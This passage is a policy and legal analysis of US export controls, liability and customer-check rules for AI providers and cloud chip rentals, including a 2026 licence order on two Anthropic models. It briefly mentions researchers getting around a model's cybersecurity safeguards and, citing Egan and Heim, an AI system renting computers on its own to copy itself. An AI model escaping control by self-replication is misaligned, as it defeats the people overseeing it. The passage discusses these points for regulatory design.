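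Congress could restore the threat by writing a right to sue into law. Senator Richard Durbin, who had chaired the 2008 hearing, introduced the Alien Tort Statute Clarification Act in 2022 to allow more suits over conduct abroad. It did not pass, and passing it now would not reverse the effect of the *Cisco* ruling, because it dealt only with where the abuse took place. Congress would also have to say expressly that victims can sue, and that they can sue those who aid and abet. Victims can also try courts in other countries, or state courts, where they might bring ordinary claims such as battery.

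### What companies pay for breaking export rules

The government can still punish illegal exports. A company that ships without a required licence can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. The maximum is a few hundred thousand dollars per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If the company broke the rules wilfully, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison for individuals. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which could hurt a large manufacturer far more than a fine.

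Three recent cases show how widely the penalties vary in relation to the sales:

| Company | Sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | About $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence, 2025 | About $45 million of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | About $140 million | 310% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | About $126 million of chip-making equipment to SMIC | About $252 million | 200% |

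Seagate kept selling to Huawei for about a year after a new rule in August 2020, while its two main competitors stopped. BIS said the fine was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit from the sales. A fine of that size may still not deter a company that thinks it is unlikely to get caught. Suppose a sale earns $100 in profit and the fine is $200. A company that sees a 40 percent chance of getting caught expects to pay $80 on average, which leaves it with $20. It expects to lose money only if the chance is above 50 percent. The real threshold is probably lower, because a company that gets caught also pays lawyers, suffers bad publicity and risks an export ban.

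Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. Prosecutors said its head of sales in China had told colleagues to use another name for the university when writing in English, because the subject was too sensitive. Requiring the sales staff to ask more questions would have added little, since they already knew who the customer was.

All three buyers were on the Entity List, so the cases show that the government can impose heavy penalties on a company that sells to a listed buyer. They are much weaker evidence that a company will be penalized for ignoring warning signs about an unlisted buyer, and most Chinese police forces were unlisted.

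### What banks pay, and what the checks achieve

Banks face much larger fines. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in the United States and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion. Prosecutors said three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, so the penalty was over four times the amount laundered. One network bribed employees with gift cards. Over about six years, the bank failed to monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18 trillion. Regulators also capped the size of its US retail business.

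Much of the case concerned the monitoring system itself. A bank that fails to maintain adequate checks breaks the law, even if nobody can prove it knew a particular customer was a criminal.

It is less clear that the checks prevent much crime. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), estimated that these rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that complying with them costs over a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals. But nobody knows precisely how much criminals earn, and the amount recovered is a poor measure of prevention because it leaves out criminals who never tried to open an account and those whom police caught with the help of bank records.

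Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the identity checks more directly in *Global Shell Games* (2012). They posed as customers and sent about 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. The firms were no more careful when the email mentioned the international rules and the penalties for breaking them, but they asked for documents less often when the customer offered extra money. Many of these firms faced much less supervision than a bank, so the experiment is better evidence about unenforced rules than about checks in general. The result fits Egan and Heim's account of American banks, which mostly ignored their reporting duty until regulators began to punish them.

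### What an AI provider would stand to lose

Suppose an AI provider notices that a software contractor seems to be using its account to help a foreign police force track members of a religious minority. The contractor pays well and isn't on any government list.

If victims' lawsuits were the only threat, the provider would have little to fear in federal court after the *Cisco* ruling. It could keep the account and risk mainly its reputation and claims in state or foreign courts. If Congress made companies liable for knowingly helping abusers, the provider's own records of the account could become evidence against it. That would give it a strong reason to close the account, but also a reason not to look closely at other accounts, unless the law treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If victims instead had to prove that the provider wanted the abuse to happen, it could study the records,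 keep the account and still expect to win.

If export penalties applied to hosted models, the provider would have a strong reason to check its customers' names against government lists. The contractor would pass that check. The provider would have to investigate further only if a rule covered this kind of customer or use and the provider saw a red flag, as it has here. Even then, it would face less risk of a penalty than a company that sold to a listed buyer, because the government would have to prove what the provider knew.

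Under a duty like a bank's, a regulator could fine the provider for having no system to notice such an account, even if no one could prove harm. This would give the provider the best reason to look, because ignorance would be no defence. But the provider would also have a reason to drop any customer who seemed risky, since losing one account costs far less than a large fine. A human rights group in the same country might lose its access along with the contractor. If the regulator inspected paperwork, the provider might also put more effort into that than into finding abusers. The regulator could instead pose as a suspicious customer, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman did, and see whether the provider asks any questions.

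## Is using a model over the internet an export?

A company that hosts a model risks export penalties for serving a customer only if giving that customer access counts as an export. From 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated remote use of American computers as a service that companies could sell abroad without a licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days, and a customer who sued over it dropped the case once the models were available again.

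### Remote computing as a service

In 2008 a company asked BIS whether renting out computing power over the internet required export licences. BIS answered in January 2009 that the service fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer exported the results of a calculation, the provider was not the exporter.

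There were exceptions. A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to the customer was exporting them. An American company also needed a licence for any service that it knew would directly help to make missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This restriction applies even when nothing is exported, so it presumably covers an AI provider that knows a customer is using its model to develop a biological weapon.

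BIS had also tried to control remote use through its rules on exporting computers. Companies could export some computers without a licence as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. In the 2009 opinion, BIS kept this condition for computers whose operators could tell who was using each one, but dropped it for clouds that spread each job over many computers, where operators could not tell.

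The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later issued two more opinions. One, on cloud computing and deemed exports, is dated January 2011 on its *Advisory Opinions* page. The other, its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned online shops whose customers run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even when the program was restricted encryption software and the user was a foreign government agency. A foreign police force could therefore use a program on an American server that the seller would have needed a licence to send it. But BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context".

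BIS wrote these opinions for particular companies on particular facts, and it warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company had told BIS that a provider could not see which program a customer was running, but an AI provider normally receives the text of every request. Officials could use this difference to argue that AI providers should have more duties, but it does not change BIS's original reason, that the provider ships nothing.

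### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners that used it to defend computer systems.

The government learned that researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that immediately requires one company to get a licence. Anthropic needed a licence to export the models to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. For individuals, "foreign person" meant anyone who was neither a US citizen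 nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, which he named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the terms, which also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This meant a French engineer at an approved company could now use Mythos. Americans with ordinary subscriptions still could not use Fable. After two weeks, officials had replaced a test of nationality with a list of approved organisations, the reverse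 of the Entity List, which names organisations to restrict.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, and Fable returned the next day. Frenkel and Swanson report that Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on standards for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

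### The legal powers behind the order

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for specific exports if they pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power before.

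The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for an order that covered everyone from Canadian lawyers to Japanese students. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that "is informed" letters normally concern sales to particular buyers, such as Chinese companies that want chips. Officials could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian lawyer, so a ban limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade. This would be a reason to check identities more carefully, but it doesn't obviously allow officials to apply a rule about certain countries to every country.

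In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House said the 2018 Act requires the department to consult other agencies and notify the public before it identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked Lutnick whether the department had done both.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review used for licence applications, and that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. This explains why BIS could send a letter without other departments' approval, but it does not clearly explain how the Commerce Department could use its power over emerging technologies without following the procedure for identifying them.

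### Whether a model is "technology"

Even a valid letter can only cover things that the EAR regulate, which are goods, software and "technology". Technology means information required for the development, production or use of another item. A jet engine blueprint counts, for example, because a factory needs it to build the engine. Lutnick did not say which items anyone would need Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use.

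Mayer Brown describes this as the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before anyone sold access to systems like these.

The weights are easier to classify. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers them the best fit for export control because they are the technology itself. In January 2025 BIS added an entry for them, 4E091, to the control list. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, it covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless the developer had published them.

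BIS never really used this entry. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026, and the control list now has no entry for model weights.

Model weights can still fall under export law, because an "is informed" letter can cover any item subject to the EAR, even one with no entry of its own on the control list. But developers can no longer check their model against a published threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish one in a temporary category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know what concerned the government.

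A control on weights would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, because they never receive the weights. It would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may include researchers the company needs to fix the problem that worries the government.

### The exception for published information

The EAR do not cover published information and software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion because it had made Fable widely available. But the public could only use Fable, not download it. If offering subscriptions counted as publishing a model, a company could avoid export controls by finding more customers. The argument would be even weaker for Mythos, which only a few partners could use.

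The exception fits open-weight models much better, because anyone can download them. It has the awkward result that the controls apply to a developer that keeps its weights, records how people use the model and can close accounts, but not to one that publishes its weights and gives up any power to stop misuse. The four House members raised a related problem when they asked whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same abilities as Fable and Mythos.

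### What a user receives

Suppose that a model is controlled technology. The government still has to show that letting somebody use it is an export.

The letter covered two kinds of export. One is sending or taking the model out of the United States. The other is a "deemed export", which happens when somebody inside the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an employer that lets an Indian engineer in Texas study controlled blueprints has made a deemed export to India.

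Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract. The lawyer gets a summary from a server in the United States, but not the model's weights, its source code or a description of how it works. Under BIS's 2014 opinion, this is not an export of software.

Using a model over the internet is also hard to call a release of technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology. Theoretical or potential access does not qualify, and even a brief look at an item may not. A user who reads a model's summary of a contract learns almost nothing about how Anthropic built the model. The same reasoning applies to a Canadian who uses Fable while visiting New York.

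The rules on ordinary software support the same conclusion. Releasing technology or source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to a foreign national in the United States is a deemed export. Releasing object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read, is not. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in Texas the object code of a controlled program, although sending the same code to India would be an export. The distinction makes sense if the deemed-export rule is meant to stop people from passing on know-how, since someone who runs a program learns little about how to write it. A person using Fable gets even less, because no part of the program reaches their computer.

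The weights themselves are harder to classify. They are long lists of numbers that a computer can use but people can't easily read, so a lawyer could argue that they resemble object code. If so, giving them to a foreign employee in California would not be a deemed export. BIS seems to have taken the opposite view in 2025, since the "E" in 4E091 marks an entry for technology, not software.

### Whether an answer could be the export

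The government might do better to treat the model's answers as the exports. Rozenshtein argues that the EAR restrict some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and that information necessary to develop or use a restricted item counts as technology. If a model gives such information to a user in another country, the provider has sent it abroad, whether or not the user saw the inside of the model. BIS allowed for this view in 2014 when it said that using cloud software might involve an export of technology.

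On this theory, the lawyer's contract summary would remain uncontrolled, while instructions for using a restricted hacking tool might need a licence. The distinction is sensible, but Lutnick did not make it. *Harvard Law Review* points out that he targeted the two models by name without mentioning individual answers or the controlled items they might relate to. When Lutnick sent the letter, the models had not yet written the answers that worried officials, so access to them gave users at most potential access to controlled information.

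A licence requirement for a model's answers would also be hard to comply with. An engineer can usually classify a machine once, before the first sale, but a model writes something new for every request. The provider would have to decide within seconds whether the answer contained controlled technology, whether somebody had already published the information, and whether the user was a foreign national. It would probably block all answers on topics involving controlled technology for everyone, which would stop some legitimate work.

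Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, by arguing that the provider's filters don't reliably stop controlled answers. Whether the order was legal would then depend partly on how well the filters worked, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

### Whether distillation changes the analysis

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A company can send a hosted model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train a model with some of the same abilities, without needing the hosted model's weights. The government could argue that access is equivalent to a release, because a foreign laboratory can use it to obtain much of what export controls are meant to protect. Anthropic has helped this argument by warning that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have copied abilities from its models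 in this way.

It is unclear whether distillation was a reason for the order. Hoefer mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this issue.

*Harvard Law Review* responds that the possibility of distillation should not turn every use of a model into a release, again drawing a comparison to object code. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, but the EAR still don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export.

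This comparison is less reassuring if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code. A government that wants to keep an ability from a rival has little reason to care whether the rival copied the weights or trained on the answers. But distillation requires many answers. It might justify treating a campaign of millions of requests as a transfer of technology, but it can't justify treating a lawyer's 20 questions a day that way. A limit on suspicious bulk use would address the danger more directly than a ban on foreigners, and it would also cover an American collecting answers for a foreign laboratory.

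### How strong the government's case is

The government's best case starts with the weights, which are probably technology. The government can add that some answers may be technology too, and that officials can't know in advance which foreign user works for a military intelligence agency. It can also argue that it needs to act quickly, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Hoefer considers this a serious reason for controlling a dangerous ability even when similar models may already have it.

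Critics can cite BIS's own opinions, which software companies had relied on for years and which were still on its website in June. They also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs more authority. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because it was still pending in June and because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

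Critics also doubt that the order did much good. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software flaws, so keeping foreigners away from Fable denied an attacker little. Whether that matters depends on which of two standards described by Hoefer the government uses. Under the first, it would control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, while under the second it would control any model that has a sensitive ability. The second is easier to apply because officials don't have to know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every advanced model. The government had not published either kind of standard.

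The government has a reasonable argument for controlling weights and a debatable one for controlling some answers. Its argument for controlling all foreign use is weak, because BIS had told companies since 2009 that remote use was not an export. An agency can change its interpretation, but Lutnick apparently assumed that the government already had this power.

Other laws cover services more directly. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so the government can sometimes cut off a customer without finding that an export took place. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", and a company could argue that a model's answers qualify. *Harvard Law Review* considers the statute an even weaker basis than export control for an order against a whole model. If a provider knows that a customer is a military intelligence agency in a country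 such as China or Russia, BIS's separate restrictions on Americans' support for such agencies probably already apply, whether or not access is an export.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. It sued the government in a federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

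A ruling in Legion's lawsuit could have settled whether using a model remotely is an export. But Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

Anthropic chose to negotiate, with good reason, since a lawsuit could have taken months or years while its newest models earned nothing. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that other companies in this position consider negotiating too. If they do, the government can keep using a legally doubtful power without a court ever examining it.

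The threat may already affect how companies release models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House in July that BIS could restrict a model if its developer skipped the voluntary process, and that the industry now knew this. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the process is when a company that stays out of it might receive a letter like Anthropic's.

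### Later rules in the United States and China

In November 2026 BIS regulated some remote computing without declaring remote use an export. Its rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies requires a licence for the chips, not the remote use. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services but does not completely overturn it.

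This resembles the condition BIS once placed on exported computers, barring certain nationals from using them remotely. BIS could perhaps do something similar with models. If an American developer copies a model's weights to a data centre in Singapore, the copy crosses a border, and BIS could make the export licence depend on who may use the model there. This would not work for a model that stays on a server in the United States, because there would be no shipment to attach the condition to.

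China has proposed a clearer rule. On 16 October its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a model containing restricted technology is deployed abroad, which normally involves copying its weights to computers there. They would not cover access through APIs, websites, apps or other online software, or technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

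The exemption would let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep selling AI services to foreign customers while the Chinese government gained more control over transfers of the technology itself. It would not stop a foreign customer from misusing a model through an API. Under the draft, a Chinese company might need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign police force's data centre, but not to let the same police use it over the internet.

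## Customer checks for rented computing power

Among customer checks for AI, those for cloud computing have gone furthest into law. A developer without enough chips can rent them through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where customers run their own software on a cloud company's computers. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies check their largest AI customers much as banks check account holders. The Commerce Department drafted similar rules in 2024, and in January 2026 it made customer checks a condition for selling certain chips to China. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

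### The Egan and Heim scheme

When Egan and Heim made their proposal, American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting their most advanced chips. Their proposal would require companies to check any customer whose project needed enough computing power to train one of the most capable models.

The threshold would be a total number of calculations. A cloud company can estimate this from its bills, because it charges by the hour for each chip and knows the chip's speed. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. The government would review the figure regularly, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer calculations. The cloud company would also track customers who buy in stages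 and start checking them before they reached the threshold.

The customer would then supply its incorporation papers, registered address, and the names of its directors and beneficial owners. The company would compare these with government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. Egan and Heim add that every customer should be a real legal entity, so that an AI system acting on its own could not rent computers to copy itself.

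The checks would continue after the customer got access. If a customer rented chips to run a finished model but its usage looked like training, the provider would have to reassess that customer. The provider would report customers to the government only if they matched a "high-risk" profile, which might include being on the Entity List, having strong ties to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, or requesting far more computing power than leading models normally need.

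A report would not automatically end the customer's access. The government would decide that through separate rules, such as a licence requirement for renting above-threshold computing to companies on the Entity List. A customer that refused to explain where its money came from could also lose access. Egan and Heim opposed cutting off all Chinese customers because they thought a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own capacity. They wanted the government to first find out how Chinese customers were using the chips.

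A customer could evade the scheme by splitting a project into pieces that each stay below the threshold. Bank customers similarly split their transactions when American banks had to report those above $10,000, until Congress made it a crime. A cloud company can look for one customer behind several of its accounts, but it can't see what that customer rents elsewhere. Egan and Heim therefore wanted cloud companies to share information, which competition law may restrict.

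They also admit that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. They suggest looking at the number of chips and how they are wired together. These tend to differ between training a model and running one, and the cloud company knows them without reading the customer's data. This makes the scheme fairly cheap and protects privacy, but the company would learn that somebody was training a large model without learning what the model was for.

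### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal grew out of concerns about hacking. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers linked to Russia had broken into American government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers. According to Allison and Triolo, the work stalled after the industry objected, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI revived it with a new focus on training large models.

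The proposal had two main duties:

- **Identification.** American IaaS providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and identify the beneficial owners. This had no computing threshold, so it would have covered a foreigner renting one small server.
- **Reports on training.** Providers would tell the department when they learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model. They would report how much computing the training would take, when it would start and finish, and how well the customer protected its systems, including any past breaches that could have exposed the model's weights.

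Both duties extended to resellers, which buy computing power from a large cloud company and sell it on. The department could also order a provider to close an account, or not to open one, if the customer was a malicious hacker or came from a country with a record of sponsoring hackers. Egan and Heim had left the rules on cutting off customers for later, but this proposal included them.

Cloud companies already had some of the information, such as names and payment details. They did not normally know how a customer tested its model or whether hackers had ever broken into its systems, so they would have had to rely on the customer to tell them. A customer planning to misuse the model would have little reason to answer honestly.

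A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suggested that developers could instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. Cloud companies would only confirm that the developer had reported. This would keep more of a French company's data out of American hands, but it would work only if every government involved wanted the reports.

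The department missed its target of issuing a final rule by the end of 2024. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the reports on training, but kept his own 2021 order on identity checks. The proposal still appears to be unfinished.

### Chinese chip buyers that check their own customers

In January 2026, customer checks became a formal condition of some chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China. Officials now consider each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

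To sell H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company that plans to rent them out, an American exporter must send BIS a description of the company's know-your-customer procedures. It must also list the company's expected remote customers that are based in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter has to confirm that no military end user or party on the Entity List will get remote access to the chips.

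Because BIS counts Chinese police as military end users, the cloud company would have to prevent a provincial police bureau from using these chips. American companies that sold servers to such bureaus in 2009 faced no comparable condition.

The conditions also cover models that customers train on the chips. The cloud company and its customers may not share such a model's weights with anyone the exporter hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees. Nor may they let a prohibited user access the model remotely. A Chinese developer that trained a chatbot on these H200s would have to refuse the police an account, even if the police never used the chips directly.

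These duties are strict as written, but the company that carries them out is in China, and the police may be its customer, its regulator or both. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the exporter's statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But it has few officers to send, and they need Beijing's permission for each visit. Even then, counting the chips would be much easier than finding out who had logged in to them.

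BIS required independent testing of the chips' performance but not an independent audit of the customer checks. Before shipment, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from every batch. BIS estimated that the new policy would bring 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies produce such estimates by formula, so the figure proves little about the actual work, but 17 minutes would be a short time to document how a cloud company screens its customers.

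### Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies

The January policy concerned chips shipped to China. A Chinese company could still rent the same or better chips in another country, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts such rentals through section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI, so the rule isn't limited to systems cleverer than people.

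Under section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. A subsidiary takes the nationality of its ultimate parent, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. Officials will decide each application individually and have not announced a presumption of refusal.

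"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as it does elsewhere in the EAR. A distributor that has seen a press release about a data centre's large Chinese customer can't avoid the rule by saying that the data centre never named its tenants. The bureau also requires exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect ownership. This goes further than its general guidance, which lets an exporter accept what a customer says unless there is a red flag.

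"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS uses to compare chips. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by this gives about 760 chips. The same calculation for other chips, from their makers' published speeds, gives these results:

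| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 335 |

This threshold is low compared with what training a leading model requires. At 40 percent of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which BIS's abandoned control on model weights applied. Section 744.24 will therefore also affect customers who train smaller models or run finished ones, as the bureau intended.

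Egan and Heim's threshold also differs from the BIS one because they wanted to count all the calculations in a project, however long it took, while BIS counts how much capacity a data centre provides. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for three years may stay below the BIS threshold, although it does far more computing than one that rents 800 for a month.

Operators can't stay below the threshold by putting the chips in several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts the chips in "linked data centres" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. But the definition does not obviously cover unrelated operators, so a Chinese company could rent 500 H100s from each of four operators without any one of them passing the threshold. Splitting the chips this way would make it awkward to train one large model, because the chips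 have to exchange data constantly, but it would matter little to a company that only wanted to run many copies of a finished model.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos or products to show people, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. Many chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, so an operator who relies on the exemption needs to find out what the customer is running. Egan and Heim's method of looking at the number of chips and their wiring might not be precise enough to tell.

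Data centres that were providing this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January, which leaves BIS about four weeks to correct any problems with the rule before the licence deadline.

### Ordinary servers, resellers and changes of use

Suppose an operator in Malaysia has 5,000 H100s. It rents 500 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company and 300 to a Thai reseller, which rents them to another Chinese company. Neither customer has a Chinese address, but BIS would treat the subsidiary as Chinese because of its parent, and the rule covers "indirect" access through a reseller. Together the two rentals come to about 12.6 million units. BIS refers in one place to "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies", so it isn't entirely clear that an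 operator must add its Chinese customers together, though Morrison Foerster's account suggests that it must.

This narrows the gap that resellers left in the Golden Shield sales, since an exporter or data centre now has to look beyond its direct customer. It may still fail, because the Malaysian operator knows only what the Thai reseller chooses to disclose about its customers.

The rule also covers changes of use, a check that traditional server sales largely escaped. If the Malaysian operator had no Chinese customers when the chips arrived and took on these two a year later, it would need a licence, even though it had not been a party to the original export. BIS can apply this duty abroad because American export law applies to the chips wherever they are. Morrison Foerster notes that the law still applies when the chips are inside a foreign-made machine, however small their share of its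 value.

Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not the general-purpose servers, databases and hard drives that Chinese police bought for years. A police force could therefore rent ordinary servers abroad to store files on a religious minority without coming under the rule.

BIS also defined the restricted customers by where their parent company is based, not by what they do. A Chinese hospital and a Chinese surveillance company of the same size are equally likely to trigger the licence requirement, and an official can tell them apart only after receiving an application. The bureau's stated concerns are weapons, cyberattacks, stolen algorithms and disinformation, but not abuses by police.

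### Who checks the checks

The companies that profit from selling and renting chips also do most of the checking. The exporter asks the data centre about its customers, and the data centre asks the customers about their owners. BIS receives a file if one of them applies for a licence, but a company that concludes it is below the threshold has no reason to apply.

BIS has some leverage over data centres that ignore the rule, because they need more American chips and may need repairs. BIS can put an operator on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to that operator. It also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing for their countries. These threats give a government like Malaysia's a reason to inspect data centres itself, and local officials can visit far more easily than American ones.

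The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to interpret and enforce a rule it did not write, which is unusual. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury has long experience with sanctions and checks by banks, which may explain the rule's emphasis on due diligence and parent companies.

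### Diversion through Southeast Asia

BIS added a separate licence requirement to address diversion, in which chips are secretly moved to a forbidden buyer rather than rented out where they are. It covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk". Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says the exporter must do monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it still comes under section 744.24 if it rents too much of the capacity to Chinese customers.

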